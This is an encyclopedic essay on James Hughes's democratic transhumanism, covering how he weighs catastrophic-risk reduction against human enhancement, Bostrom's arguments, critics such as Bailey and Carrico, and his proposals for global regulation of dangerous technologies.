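# James Hughes and democratic transhumanism on technological risk and human enhancement

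## Who is James Hughes, and why might preventing catastrophe compete with promoting enhancement?

James Hughes is an American sociologist and bioethicist who named his political position "democratic transhumanism". Transhumanists believe that people may and should use technology to go beyond present human limits of health, lifespan and ability. They favour human enhancement, which means using drugs, genetic changes, implants or other technology to raise abilities above the normal range as well as to treat illness. Hughes combines this view with social democracy. In his book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), he argues that people should be free to enhance themselves and that governments should make the technology safe and available to everyone. He earned his doctorate at the University of Chicago, where he taught bioethics, and later became an associate provost at UMass Boston.

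Some of the technologies that Hughes wants people to have could also do enormous harm. The skills needed to develop a gene therapy, for instance, overlap with those needed to engineer a virus. Anyone who wants both safety and enhancement therefore has to decide what to do when the two conflict. Ten more years of caution might lower the chance of disaster but keep a life-extending treatment from people who will die waiting for it. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, Hughes's early ally, argued in 2002 and 2003 that reducing the risk should come first.

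### Three camps

The libertarian transhumanists of around 2000 did not face this problem. They relied on individual choice and free markets, distrusted state regulation, and gathered around the Extropy Institute, which Max More and Tom Morrow founded in California in 1992. "Extropy" is their word for the opposite of entropy. One of More's early principles was "spontaneous order", the belief that markets and voluntary dealings produce order without a state. In 2000 More softened this to "open society" and denied that his philosophy was libertarian. In *The Politics of Transhumanism*, Hughes (2002) doubted that More's followers had moved with him, and cited a poll of the extropian email list in which 56 per cent of respondents called themselves libertarians or anarchists. He also reported that when list members raised the possibility of catastrophe, others generally dismissed it as easy to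 remedy or as worth accepting for such large rewards. The poll supports his doubt about More's followers, at least for those who answered it. His account of how list members responded to talk of catastrophe rests on his own reading of the list, and he was a critic of the group.

Bioconservatives, on the left or the right, oppose using technology to alter human nature. Two of the best known, Leon Kass and Francis Fukuyama, sat on President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics, which Kass chaired. Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) describes their different worries. Kass feared that mastery over the body would empty birth, sex, work and ageing of their meaning, and he thought that widespread revulsion at a practice deserved respect even when nobody could explain it. Fukuyama feared oppression, because he thought that equal rights rest on something all humans share, which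 he called "Factor X", and that enhancement might destroy it. The bioethicists George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi went further and proposed laws to make inheritable genetic modification of humans a crime against humanity.

The conflict between safety and enhancement hardly arises for people in either camp. Those who see enhancement itself as the danger can support a ban without losing anything they value, and those who consider catastrophe remote or tolerable have little reason to slow down. The conflict is pressing only for people who take both the promise and the danger seriously, as the third camp, the World Transhumanist Association, did.

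Bostrom and the British utilitarian David Pearce founded the association in early 1998, by Bostrom's account (Hughes gives 1997). They wanted it to include transhumanists of all political views and to be more academically respectable than the extropian scene had been. Hughes served as its executive director, and he and Bostrom kept revising the *Transhumanist FAQ* after the association adopted it in 2001. The association's other founding text, the Transhumanist Declaration, has an article saying that it would be tragic if technophobia and needless prohibitions kept the benefits of technology from arriving, and also tragic if a disaster or war involving advanced technology wiped out intelligent life. Hughes pointed to this article as a clear departure from the extropians. But the article doesn't rank the two tragedies, so it doesn't help a reader choose between a faster and a safer policy.

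### The institute and its founders

In 2004 Hughes and Bostrom founded a think tank, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET); the non-profit directory Idealist lists both as founders. Bostrom quotes its early mission as being to "promote the ethical use of technology to expand human capacities". As worded, the goal is enhancement, pursued ethically.

IEET's present mission is wider. Its website describes the institute's purpose as spreading ideas about how democratic societies can use new technology to make people freer and happier, and singles out human enhancement among the technologies that matter most. The institute believes progress can do this as long as the technologies are safe and equitably distributed. It calls this outlook "technoprogressive", a broader label than democratic transhumanism for left-of-centre support of technological change under democratic control.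 It repeated the formula in its *2024 Progress Report 2025 Plans* (2024).

The institute now groups its work under three headings. Under health and longevity, it argues for making longer, healthier lives a policy priority and opposes ageist and ableist attitudes that limit access to health technology. Under global democracy and security, it works to strengthen global democratic institutions and presses for policies that reduce catastrophic risks to humanity and the biosphere. Under political empowerment, it covers ways technology could give citizens more control over decisions that affect them. The institute also publishes an open-access journal. An affiliated research hub at the University of Turin held its first conference, *HEET 2026*, on human enhancement, artificial intelligence and quantum technology in April 2026. The institute does not state whether reducing catastrophic risk or extending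 life should take priority if the two conflict.

Bostrom's main work moved elsewhere almost at once. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *FHI Final Report*, he founded the institute at Oxford in 2005, at first for three years. On its first web page, the institute promised "humanity's best effort at understanding its own long-term prospects". Its plan included studying how technology might change human beings, so Bostrom had not left enhancement to Hughes. The institute closed after 19 years amid what it called, in a farewell statement quoted in Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, "increasing administrative headwinds" from the university's philosophy faculty.

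### Bostrom's case for putting risk first

The argument for ranking safety first predates both institutes. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), published in the World Transhumanist Association's own journal, defined an existential risk as a threat that could wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". An engineered virus that killed everyone would meet this definition, but a world war fought with conventional weapons would not, however horrible, because survivors could rebuild. Societies have learned to manage most dangers by trial and error, and Bostrom argued that this method is useless against a disaster that leaves nobody to learn from it. He thought it misguided to put the overall probability of existential disaster below 25 per cent.

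From this Bostrom drew a rule of thumb he called "Maxipok", which says to maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. He offered it as a guide to priorities and allowed that there are other moral aims. He made the fuller argument in "Astronomical Waste" (2003), which puts avoiding extinction ahead of speeding up progress. An advanced civilisation spread over many star systems could support an immense number of good lives, so every year of delay in building one forgoes immense value. But extinction would forgo all the value of the future, whereas delay would forgo only a tiny fraction of it, because the future could be so long.

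A simple model makes the comparison exact. Suppose that a good future would last T years, that each year has the same value, that humanity has a probability p of getting there, and that a policy of caution delays its start by d years. The expected number of good years is then

p × (T − d).

Suppose T is one billion and p is 0.75, the most hopeful figure Bostrom's estimate allows. With no delay, the expected number of years is 750 million. A ten-year delay that changes nothing else reduces this by seven and a half years. Cutting the risk of disaster by one percentage point, so that p rises to 0.76, adds ten million. A delay would have to last about 13 million years to cancel that gain, which fits Bostrom's statement in "Astronomical Waste" that a one-point reduction is worth a delay of over ten million years. A ten-year pause makes up for the lost years if it lowers the risk by about eight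 parts in a billion.

This result depends largely on the size of T. If the good future would last only a century, the same ten-year pause would use up a tenth of it, and a one-percentage-point cut in risk would not make up for the loss (0.76 × 90 is 68.4, against 75 with no pause). The model also doesn't show that a given pause lowers risk. In 2002 Bostrom himself called for "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them, such as developing vaccines before biological weapons. He wanted to speed up intelligence augmentation, a form of enhancement, because he thought cleverer people and societies would handle the other dangers better. He acknowledged in a note that it would also make wicked people more effective.

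The model's more disputed assumption is that a person born in a million years counts as much as someone alive today. Bostrom put deaths at 150,000 a day, or about 55 million a year, in a world of roughly six billion people. If only people now living matter, and the awaited technology would end death from age and disease, a ten-year delay would mean some 550 million deaths, while a one-percentage-point cut in the risk of extinction would save 60 million lives in expectation. By this crude calculation, which reverses the model's conclusion, the cut is worth a delay of only about thirteen months.

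Bostrom recognised this difficulty in 2002, when he wrote that if what is desirable includes the survival of people now alive, even a smooth transition eighty years away would amount to a major existential risk. He left open whether that survival should be included. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) took the standpoint of existing people and found that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting for the sake of early superintelligence, which he compared to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He was not retracting his earlier view, since an introductory note to the online version explains that he had set aside the impersonal standpoint on which one minimises existential risk. The case for "safety first" therefore depends on the standpoint one takes as well as on probabilities.

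### How a failure to enhance can count as a catastrophe

The two aims can be traded against each other, but they also overlap, because the second half of Bostrom's definition of existential risk concerns humanity's potential. As he understood it in 2002, that potential includes "posthumanity", a society of beings with much greater intellectual and physical capacities and much longer lives than ours. He therefore listed, beside sudden extinction (a "bang"), an outcome he called a "crunch", in which human life goes on but the development into posthumanity is permanently thwarted. This could happen because we exhaust the resources a technical civilisation needs, because a world government, perhaps under a religious or ecological movement, stops progress for good, or because the technology proves too hard to develop. Even the last of these counts as an existential disaster, though it kills nobody.

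A pause therefore differs in kind from a permanent ban. By the arithmetic above, a pause of decades loses almost nothing, while a permanent ban would itself be a catastrophe of the kind caution is meant to prevent. This matters for any plan to control technology worldwide, whether Bill Joy's call in 2000 to give up certain lines of research or the milder oversight Hughes later proposed. In practice, the overlap mattered less to Bostrom than one might expect. He judged crunches much less probable than bangs and advised readers not to let them dominate their thinking.

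### Should the study of risk include transhumanist values?

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, then researchers at Oxford and Cambridge, objected to the blurring itself. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they argue that the leading approach to existential risk has built a contested moral outlook into what ought to be a study of dangers. They call it the "techno-utopian approach" and trace it to transhumanism, to a utilitarianism that seeks the greatest total well-being, and to the view that effects on the far future matter most. Their example is a humanity that lives sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress. Bostrom's definition counts both this and extinction in a nuclear war next year as existential catastrophes. Putting two outcomes in one class does not make them equally bad, but maxipok does treat them alike because it only distinguishes outcomes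 that are okay from those that are not.

Cremer and Kemp suspect that few people would accept this. They cite a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association in which 90 per cent of the 760 respondents were men, with a median age in the early thirties. The survey covers only people who joined, and they acknowledge that nobody knows how many others would agree with transhumanist premises if asked. They also concede that an unpopular view may be true. But they object to people with an unusual idea of the good future having the power to decide for everyone which risks are worth running, when transhumanists and others disagree about whether slower or faster progress is the danger. They want researchers to study the causes of extinction and global catastrophe separately from the ethics of extinction and of different possible societies. They credit Bostrom with stating his values openly, whereas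 later definitions in terms of "potential" or "expected value" obscure the values behind them.

The obvious remedy, defining existential risk as human extinction alone, has an awkward result that Torres (2015) had already noticed in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an essay on the IEET's website: if our descendants gradually became a different and better species, *Homo sapiens* would be extinct, and the definition would class a welcome change as a disaster. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) makes a similar point without addressing Cremer and Kemp. She considers the definition "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life", which allows for posthuman successors but does not require them. She finds even this too narrow, since it leaves out a permanent totalitarian regime, or a nuclear war after which a small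 remnant lives at subsistence level forever. Someone who is not a transhumanist could also want to count these outcomes as existential catastrophes.

This is a good reason to look beyond extinction, but it answers only part of the objection. Greaves then defines existential catastrophe by the loss of value, with premature extinction as the benchmark. Whether the quiet billion years would qualify under this definition depends on how much better a posthuman future would have been, and transhumanists and their critics still disagree about that. Hughes has less need than Bostrom to win this argument, because he bases his case for enhancement on the right of individuals to control their own bodies. That right would stand even if a world without posthumans were no catastrophe.

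## Why did Hughes want democratic governments, and not markets alone, to govern enhancement?

Hughes and the libertarian transhumanists both claimed a right to control one's own body, but the libertarians concluded from it that the state should not interfere. Hughes thought they had overlooked how little people gain from this right if they cannot afford a treatment, cannot tell a sound one from a fraud, or live in a country whose voters have banned it. In *Democratic Transhumanism 2.0*, Hughes (2002) cited the economist Amartya Sen for the view that real freedom requires health care, education and some limit on inequality. That essay made the case directly to the libertarians, and *Citizen Cyborg* turned it into a programme two years later.

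### Rights for persons, whether or not they are human

Hughes argues that rights belong to persons, meaning self-aware beings, rather than to humans as such. In *The Compatibility of Religious and Transhumanist Views of Metaphysics, Suffering, Virtue* (2007), he presented this as the natural extension of liberal democratic thought, because if sex and race are irrelevant to moral standing, so is species. On this view, a great ape, an intelligent machine or a posthuman could hold rights, while a fetus or a brain-dead patient would not. The theory also gives him an answer to Fukuyama, since changing human nature cannot destroy the basis of equal rights if they never rested on a shared human nature.

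The reviewer of *Citizen Cyborg* for Betterhumans (2005), an admirer of Leon Kass, thought the theory dangerous, arguing that once a society measures awareness to decide who counts, the powerful will decide who falls short. According to the review, Hughes classes embryos, fetuses and people with profound cognitive disabilities as "property" or "sentient property", with at most a right not to suffer unnecessarily. The reviewer inferred that infants would lose their protection too, since they are not self-aware either. The review allows that Hughes intended no oppression, but the objection doesn't depend on his intentions. Any test that admits an ape for its abilities can exclude a human who lacks them, so Hughes needs either a very low threshold or a separate reason to protect infants. The reviewer's alternative, that human life matters because it is human, avoids this problem but gives no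 guidance on how to treat an intelligent machine.

The same reviewer noticed a tension between free choice and a passage in which Hughes says parents are obliged to have enhanced children once enhancement is safe and available. Hughes seems to have meant a moral duty more than a legal one, since he would apparently let parents deliberately have a disabled child if they paid for the procedure themselves. Still, he did not propose an unlimited right to choose. The publisher's summary of *Citizen Cyborg* lists among the book's questions which technologies should be mandatory, voluntary or forbidden.

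### What markets could not do

Hughes admitted that he could not prove social democracy superior to a free market, because nobody has observed a perfectly free market to compare it with. He wrote that political convictions "are largely a matter of faith". He therefore argued from what libertarian transhumanists already believed.

Most of them accepted that nanotechnology, genetic engineering and artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe through war, terrorism or accident. Markets usually deal with harm through liability. A firm that must pay for damage, or insure against it, has a reason to be careful. Liability fails if the biosphere is destroyed, because no insurer could pay and nobody would be left to claim. Hughes concluded that only governments could take the necessary precautions, and he noted that Max More had moved in the same direction. This is probably his strongest argument,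 but it covers only technologies capable of such damage, so it gives no reason to regulate a memory pill, for example.

He also expected markets to leave out much of the public. He thought automation would put people out of work, and that without a guaranteed income and shorter hours they might turn to smashing machines. Overly generous patents would slow research and keep prices high. *Humanist transhumanism*, a sympathetic review in Boing Boing, singled out the proposal in *Citizen Cyborg* for special patent rules that would let scientists in poor countries reuse medicines patented in rich ones. A libertarian could accept the criticism of patents, since governments grant them.

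Hughes also argued that posthumans would need courts, civil rights and allies among other minorities to keep them safe, because they would be heavily outnumbered. He was replying to some libertarians who imagined that posthumans could defend themselves with better weapons and faster reflexes. Members of his own organisation, the World Transhumanist Association, were unsure that even these protections would be enough. Reynolds (2008), in *Transhumanists as Nihilists*, reported from the association's third survey that only 46 per cent believed humans and posthumans could live together in one society and polity. Reynolds, a critic of the movement, took this to imply that most members foresaw serious conflict, although some of the other 54 per cent may have been undecided.

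Finally, Hughes accused the libertarians of inconsistency. They followed the economist Friedrich Hayek in praising the market as an order that nobody designed, yet they wanted to replace chance with design in the human body. This charge is weaker than it looks, because Hayek's main argument was that no planner can collect the knowledge scattered among millions of buyers and sellers, and a person redesigning one body does not need that knowledge. Hughes made a stronger argument when he added that markets depend on laws, courts and police, and so are no more natural than democracies.

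### Does regulation prevent bans?

The argument that matters most for the relation between safety and enhancement concerns public opinion. Hughes wrote that only "believable and effective state-based policies" would reassure "skittish publics" that the new technologies need not be banned. Put together with what he said about inequality, the reasoning runs:

1. Voters will want to ban enhancement if they think it dangerous or expect only the rich to benefit.
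2. Only a government that tests treatments and helps to pay for them can convince voters otherwise.
3. Transhumanists who oppose such a government therefore make bans more likely.

If this is right, regulating risk helps bring about enhancement, at least for medical technologies whose worst effects fall on the patient.

Suppose a hypothetical genetic treatment costs $100,000 and adds five healthy years to the average patient's life, but an undetected flaw gives one patient in fifty a fatal cancer within three years. A national ban would spare residents the cancer but deny them the extra years, except for those who could afford to travel abroad for treatment. Hughes (2009) recalled in *TechnoProgressive Biopolitics and Human Enhancement* that when Italy restricted assisted reproduction in 2004, women with enough money went elsewhere in Europe. He concluded that national bans penalise only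 the poor.

Without regulation, clinics would immediately sell the treatment to anyone with $100,000. The public would then see a product that kills some of its rich buyers and makes the rest healthier. Hughes expected such scandals to set back acceptance of the whole field, and he thought frauds in cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them, had already shown how this could happen.

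Under safety review, a three-year trial on 500 volunteers would produce about ten cancers, so the flaw would be hard to miss, and the makers could try to correct it. A public insurer would then decide whether to pay for the treatment. In 2009 Hughes proposed that insurers ignore the distinction between therapy and enhancement and ask how many quality-adjusted life years (the equivalent of years in full health) a treatment buys per dollar. A corrected version of this treatment would cost $20,000 per quality-adjusted life year, and an insurer willing to spend $50,000 per quality-adjusted life year would cover it for everyone. But the review would also delay the treatment, and some people who would have lived longer with it would die in the meantime.

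Whether review increases access overall depends on how much it changes the chance of a ban. Suppose the treatment would be useful for H years before something better replaced it, that review delays it by d years, and that voters impose a lasting ban at the outset with probability q if there is no review and r if there is. The expected years of legal use are

(1 − q) × H without review, and (1 − r) × (H − d) with it.

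Let H be 30 years, d three years and r 10 per cent. Review then gives 24.3 expected years of access, which is the better result if the chance of a ban without review exceeds 19 per cent. If review takes ten years, the threshold rises to 40 per cent. The calculation leaves out the patients whom a trial saves from the cancer, so it understates the case for review. But if review has no effect on the chance of a ban, each year of review is a year of access lost, and safety and enhancement conflict again. Hughes said that regulators should demand proof of safety without giving way to "vague Luddite anxieties", but he did not say how long a review could last before it amounted to a ban.

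### Bailey's evidence from Europe

Ronald Bailey, a libertarian science writer, thought the evidence contradicted Hughes. In Reason's *Trans-Human Expressway*, he pointed out that the European social democracies Hughes admired were already restricting this research. Germany, Austria and Norway banned the creation of human embryonic stem cell lines, and Britain outlawed some genetic tests that parents could use to choose among embryos. Private research in these areas remained legal in the United States, where Hughes thought social democracy was too weak.

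This shows that a strong regulatory state does not guarantee permission. Hughes had claimed only that such a state was necessary. The American case counts against that too, though less clearly, because Congress was then considering a bill to criminalise research that used embryos. Britain supports Hughes's case more than Bailey allowed. Bailey listed it among the countries that outlawed therapeutic cloning and stem cell research, but British law permitted both under licence, and in 2004 its fertility regulator licensed scientists to clone human embryos for research. In 2015 Parliament legalised mitochondrial donation, which changes DNA that a child inherits, again under licence. A trusted regulator plausibly made the votes for these laws easier to win.

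Yet Britain allowed these techniques to study or prevent disease, and it still forbids parents to select embryos for non-medical traits. The US National Academies found the same divide in surveys of Americans, with considerable support for gene therapy and genetic engineering to improve health, including that of unborn children, and more anxiety about enhancement. A safety agency can tell people whether a treatment will hurt them, but it can't settle whether anyone should pursue enhancement at all.

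Some opponents want regulation to take the form of prohibition. Left-wing critics of inheritable genetic modification wrote in the Center for Genetics and Society's *All in the Genes* that rules against such technologies were already working well in over four dozen countries. They feared that expensive procedures would deepen inequality, a worry that public funding might ease. By 2009 Hughes had narrowed the claim. He thought independent regulation and universal health care could win over left-wing critics who cared about safety and fairness, but not people who revered human uniqueness. This narrower claim is believable for therapies and for enhancements that resemble them, such as drugs to slow ageing, but the evidence for it is thin for openly chosen improvements, such as higher intelligence in children.

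### What a majority may decide

Bailey also objected on principle that questions about birth, death and the meaning of life belong to private conscience, and that citizens should no more vote on them than on whom someone sleeps with. He reminded Hughes that elected representatives, not corporations, had ordered the sterilisation of tens of thousands of Americans.

Hughes can condemn the sterilisations on his own terms, since they violated people's control over their own bodies, the principle from which he starts. In 2002 he had asked for a liberal democratic state that protects the right of minorities to experiment on themselves, which goes beyond majority rule. But constitutional rights would provide that protection by limiting what the majority may do, and this is much of what Bailey wanted. Hughes's better reply is that legislatures can ban enhancement whether or not transhumanists approve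 of regulation, as the European laws showed, so libertarians who decline to help write the rules let their opponents write them.

Bailey also complained that Hughes wanted to redistribute wealth without asking how people create it. Another free-market reviewer, in TechNewsWorld's *Future Humans*, dismissed the public health care and redistribution in *Citizen Cyborg* as old socialist ideas. Bailey did like one passage, in which Hughes conceded that if the rich get more enhancements at first, "it's probably still good for the rest of us in the long term", because their spending on life extension, implants and the like will make the technology cheaper and better. Bailey took this to mean that Hughes would choose progress over equality if he had to.

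The concession shows that Hughes would not hold back a safe treatment until everyone could have it. But his example, life extension, is awkward. Dale Carrico, a Berkeley lecturer on the left, observed in *Using Technology to Deepen Democracy* (2004) that Americans hardly mind when the rich get better gadgets first, but mind a good deal when only the rich get life-saving treatment. Life extension is closer to life-saving treatment. Hughes was also less patient in *Democratic Transhumanism* (2006), where he urged equal access as soon as possible so that the Singularity, a future period of extremely rapid change, would not leave society permanently unequal. If such a change were near, prices might not fall in time.

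### Better people or better institutions?

The political theorists Bell and Taillandier, in *Cosmos-Politanism* (2024), claim that most transhumanists expect people to flourish mainly through re-engineered biology and only secondarily through institutional changes such as fairer rules or better forms of democracy. The claim fits the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, who suggested in the 1920s that selective breeding might one day change human character as quickly as reformers change institutions. Among recent figures, Bell and Taillandier focus on More and Bostrom and mention Hughes only in passing.

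Hughes is an exception to the order of priority that Bell and Taillandier describe, though they wrote "most", so one exception does not refute them. He puts health insurance, safety agencies and civil rights first, because without them he expects enhancement to reach few people or to be banned. Yet he shares the underlying ambition, since he also hoped that biological change would achieve some political goals. In the 2002 essay he looked forward to a time when every human would have enough intelligence to be an active citizen, artificial wombs would free women from the burdens of pregnancy, and people could change their weight, sex or racial features so easily that oppression based on the body would shrink to a matter of taste. Many on the left would object that racism is a fault in the racist and should not be remedied by altering the victim's skin. Bostrom, by Bell and Taillandier's account,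 also wanted the state to subsidise beneficial enhancements and outlaw harmful ones, which puts him nearer to Hughes than to More.

### Carrico and the alliance with libertarians

Carrico helped spread the word "technoprogressive" and shared Hughes's wish for regulated technology with fairly distributed benefits, but he refused to call himself a transhumanist. Hughes thought that attitudes to biotechnology formed a new political axis, partly independent of left and right, so the left could ally with libertarians on some issues and with left-wing bioconservatives on others. Carrico denied that any such independent axis existed. He argued that who pays for a technology, who owns it and who bears its risks are ordinary political questions, and that a movement that is "for technology" but neutral about them will end up serving those who already hold power. He saw no need for a movement, since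 anyone can support safe, consensual and publicly funded medicine without one. He also suspected transhumanists of measuring people against an ideal body that many disabled people do not want.

Surveys of the association's members give Hughes some support. Among the more than 1,100 people who answered two early surveys, he reported, 94 per cent thought openness to new technology wiser than attempts to ban it, a degree of agreement that crossed party lines. The same members were far from agreed on politics, as the breakdown that Hughes (2006), in *Politics of the WTA*, gave for surveys of 2003 and 2005 makes plain. (He elsewhere dated the first of them to 2004.)

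| Political description | 2003 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Libertarian, including "European liberal" | 23% | 22% |
| Socialist | 14% | 17% |
| Progressive, including Green and social democrat | 21% | 21% |
| Moderate | 7% | 8% |
| Conservative | 4% | 2% |
| Advocate of a future political system | 8% | 10% |
| Other | 9% | 7% |
| Not political | 15% | 12% |

Hughes later said that progressives outnumbered libertarians by two to one. On these figures, the left as a whole outnumbered libertarians by about 1.7 to one in 2005. The ratio exceeds two to one only if one excludes the European liberals, whom he had counted as libertarians. Either way, the left was the largest bloc but not a majority.

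By Hughes's 2012 account, the alliance between left and libertarian transhumanists held until 2008, when the financial crisis made economic quarrels harder to set aside. In 2009 libertarians and Singularitarians (people who expect machines smarter than humans to transform the world abruptly) campaigned for control of the association's board and pushed out the left. The association took the name Humanity+ the same year. Hughes wrote that the victors, with money from the investor Peter Thiel, went on to dominate the wider movement, although most transhumanists still leaned left. He was on the losing side and wrote as a partisan, but his account supports Carrico's warning about the alliance more than his own hopes for it.

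Carrico had also insisted that belief in the Singularity was central to transhumanism, whereas Hughes treated it as a subculture. The results of a 2013 institute survey, which drew a little over 400 replies, fit Carrico's view better. In *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism* (2013), Hughes reported that almost half the respondents supported both outlooks to some extent and a quarter supported transhumanism alone, so about two in three supporters of transhumanism were also sympathetic to singularitarianism. Of those who answered, 48 per cent called themselves technoprogressive. Even in that group, 14 per cent also chose a label from the libertarian right, according to the IEET.

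## How would Hughes control dangerous technologies without banning them?

A national drug agency can keep a faulty treatment off its own market, but it can't stop an engineered virus that escapes from a laboratory abroad. Hughes wanted global regulation for dangers that cross borders. He set out his plan in reply to a proposal that humanity give up some of the research.

### Joy's case for relinquishment

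Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, made that proposal in an essay for Wired (2000). He feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because a virus, a microscopic machine or an intelligent robot, unlike a bomb, could multiply after a single accident or attack. Nuclear weapons also require scarce materials and large state programmes, while Joy expected the newer technologies to require mostly knowledge, which anyone can copy. He saw companies developing them for profit, with no clear line between civilian and military work.

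Joy considered defences and rejected them. The nanotechnologist Eric Drexler had proposed an immune system for the biosphere, made of tiny machines that would destroy dangerous replicators. Joy objected that it might attack the biosphere itself, and he expected shields against engineered germs and robots to have similar side effects. The only realistic option he saw was relinquishment, which meant "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, followed by the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. He wanted inspection on an unprecedented scale, both online and at physical sites, and a code of ethics requiring scientists to blow the whistle. He admitted that people would lose some privacy.

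Joy did not want to abandon whole fields. He thought rice engineered to contain vitamin A was probably a good thing, if its makers took proper care. But he never listed the research that should stop, so it is unclear how much human enhancement his policy would allow. He did warn against pursuing "near immortality" without considering the added risk of extinction.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) answered within months in *Promise and Peril*, arguing that these developments were inevitable and calling for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight.

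### Why Hughes rejected relinquishment

Hughes called Joy's essay a "Luddite jeremiad", but he agreed with much of it. Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, accepted all three dangers Joy described. He had the firmest evidence for engineered pathogens. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice had accidentally produced a mousepox that killed every animal it infected. Gene therapy carries a related risk, because a virus that spreads beneficial genes efficiently through a patient could do more harm if it escaped and mutated. He considered self-replicating nanomachines more speculative. One study he cited estimated that they could eat the Earth's biomass in about a week, but found they would probably starve, overheat or grow slowly enough for people to respond. He considered self-willed artificial intelligence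 the most speculative danger, but thought even the slightest chance of such a catastrophe had to be taken seriously.

Hughes's plan has no rule for deciding when a promising technology is too dangerous to develop. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to Hughes, Arthur Compton suggested that it would be better to lose the war than to accept a risk of three in a million or higher. With roughly 2.3 billion people then alive, that risk equals about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting later generations. Hughes asked whether this was the right limit and how large a reward could justify risking human existence, but he answered neither question.

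Hughes's first objection to relinquishment was political. The technologies have both beneficial and destructive uses, and governments had never agreed to give up nuclear technology while it also supplied electricity. He expected them to be just as unwilling to give up new medicines and cleaner industry. This is an argument against the moratorium on all nanotechnology research that the campaign group ETC wanted. It is a weaker argument against Joy, who wanted to stop only the most dangerous work.

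Hughes also argued that defence needs research. Scientists cannot develop and test a smallpox vaccine without working on smallpox, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its germ weapons programme after signing the 1972 convention. A country that had honoured a complete research ban would have been poorly prepared for an attack by one that had not.

Finally, Hughes pointed to natural threats, such as new epidemics and asteroids, and to the billions of people who would die of age-related disease this century. Over decades, he suggested, renunciation "may be more existentially risky than technological progress". Natural threats alone are unlikely to make this true. *Homo sapiens* has survived for about 3,000 centuries. If natural threats had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing extinction each century, the chance of surviving this long would have been about 5 per cent (0.999³⁰⁰⁰). The natural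 risk is therefore probably lower, although the inference isn't conclusive, because only survivors can look back on such a record. Deaths from ageing are a serious harm of delay, but they do not threaten the species. Hughes's comparison is more convincing if some governments or terrorists would go on developing weapons while everyone else gave up the means of defence.

### The proposed regime

Hughes thought voluntary codes could gain time but could not replace international law. In this he went further than Kurzweil had in 2000. The existing rules were weak. Governments may ignore the food safety standards set by the Codex Alimentarius, a United Nations body, and most states did not faithfully match their laws to international agreements on dangerous technology.

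Hughes wanted international agencies with the power to check what happened inside each country. A state that broke the rules would face economic sanctions and, as a last resort, military force. He noted that governments already accepted a duty to police their own firms for patent and copyright violations, under threat of international sanctions.

Hughes had gone further in *Citizen Cyborg*. As quoted in Reason, he proposed that the United Nations should have the "authority to tax corporations and nations" and a "permanent standing international army", and that its agencies should regulate the health and environmental risks of new technologies worldwide. This put him well outside academic opinion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government*, practically nobody in the scholarly debates it surveys supports a coercive, centralised world government. Hughes would have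 kept national governments, but his United Nations would have had two of the main powers of a state, taxation and an army.

Hughes wanted automated surveillance in addition to inspectors, because dangerous biological work can take place in a very small laboratory. Satellites would scan for the heat given off by runaway nanomachines, the World Health Organization's outbreak network would identify new diseases, and the groups that fight computer viruses would work with police and cyberwarfare agencies to watch for self-willed AI.

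Hughes would require laboratories to account for their specimens and vet their staff. For machines that make DNA to order, he adopted a proposal by the Harvard biologist George Church. Manufacturers would fit each machine with an electronic locator, program it to refuse dangerous sequences, sell it only to approved laboratories and register it with an international authority. National and international bodies would review certain kinds of research before publication and remove dangerous details. In 2005, even Kurzweil and Joy had jointly condemned the online publication of the 1918 influenza genome.

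Suppose a technician tries to print part of the smallpox genome. The machine should block the job and send an alert, and inspectors should visit. If the government turns them away, it faces sanctions. If the virus gets out anyway, the outbreak network should detect it in time for doctors to use a vaccine developed in advance.

Most alerts would be false, however. If ten of every million experiments were dangerous, and the system caught nine of them but also flagged 1 per cent of the harmless ones, it would produce about 10,000 alerts per million experiments, and fewer than one in a thousand would be real. Inspectors could use the alerts to decide where to look, but they would still need permission to enter many laboratories doing harmless work.

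The last part of Hughes's plan was public funding for defences and for safer designs, such as genetically modified crops with sterile seeds, or replicators that cannot copy themselves without a particular material. Companies have little reason to prepare for a catastrophe that may never happen, and the American government had struggled to interest drug firms in vaccines against biological weapons. A tax on the firms that profit from risky technologies would help to pay for the work. Hughes contrasted this with Superfund, the American programme for cleaning up toxic sites, which he said had left taxpayers with the bill. But Congress originally financed Superfund largely through taxes on the oil and chemical industries, so it was closer to his proposal than he realised. Those taxes lapsed in 1995, which suggests that such a levy is hard to keep in place.

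### Would states let the inspectors in?

Hughes tested his plan against two precedents. One was the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957 to promote the safe use of nuclear power and later given the job of checking that states did not divert material to weapons. He credited such agencies with the only progress so far, "and that slight". The United Nations could not force Iraq, Iran or North Korea to cooperate, and neither the United States nor Russia would accept inspections at any time and place.

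Iraq provides stronger evidence for inspection than Hughes allowed. In March 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency reported no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, and searches after the American invasion confirmed this. But the agency had missed Iraq's secret programme before the 1991 war, when it mainly visited sites that Iraq had declared. Inspectors can establish the facts if they have wide access, but they cannot make governments act on their findings.

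The Biological Weapons Convention, his other precedent, came into force in 1975 without inspectors. In the 1990s its members began negotiating a protocol to add them. The Bush administration rejected the draft protocol in 2001, but the United States stayed in the convention. Hughes mistakenly wrote that the administration had withdrawn the country from the convention that year to protect commercial and biodefence secrets.

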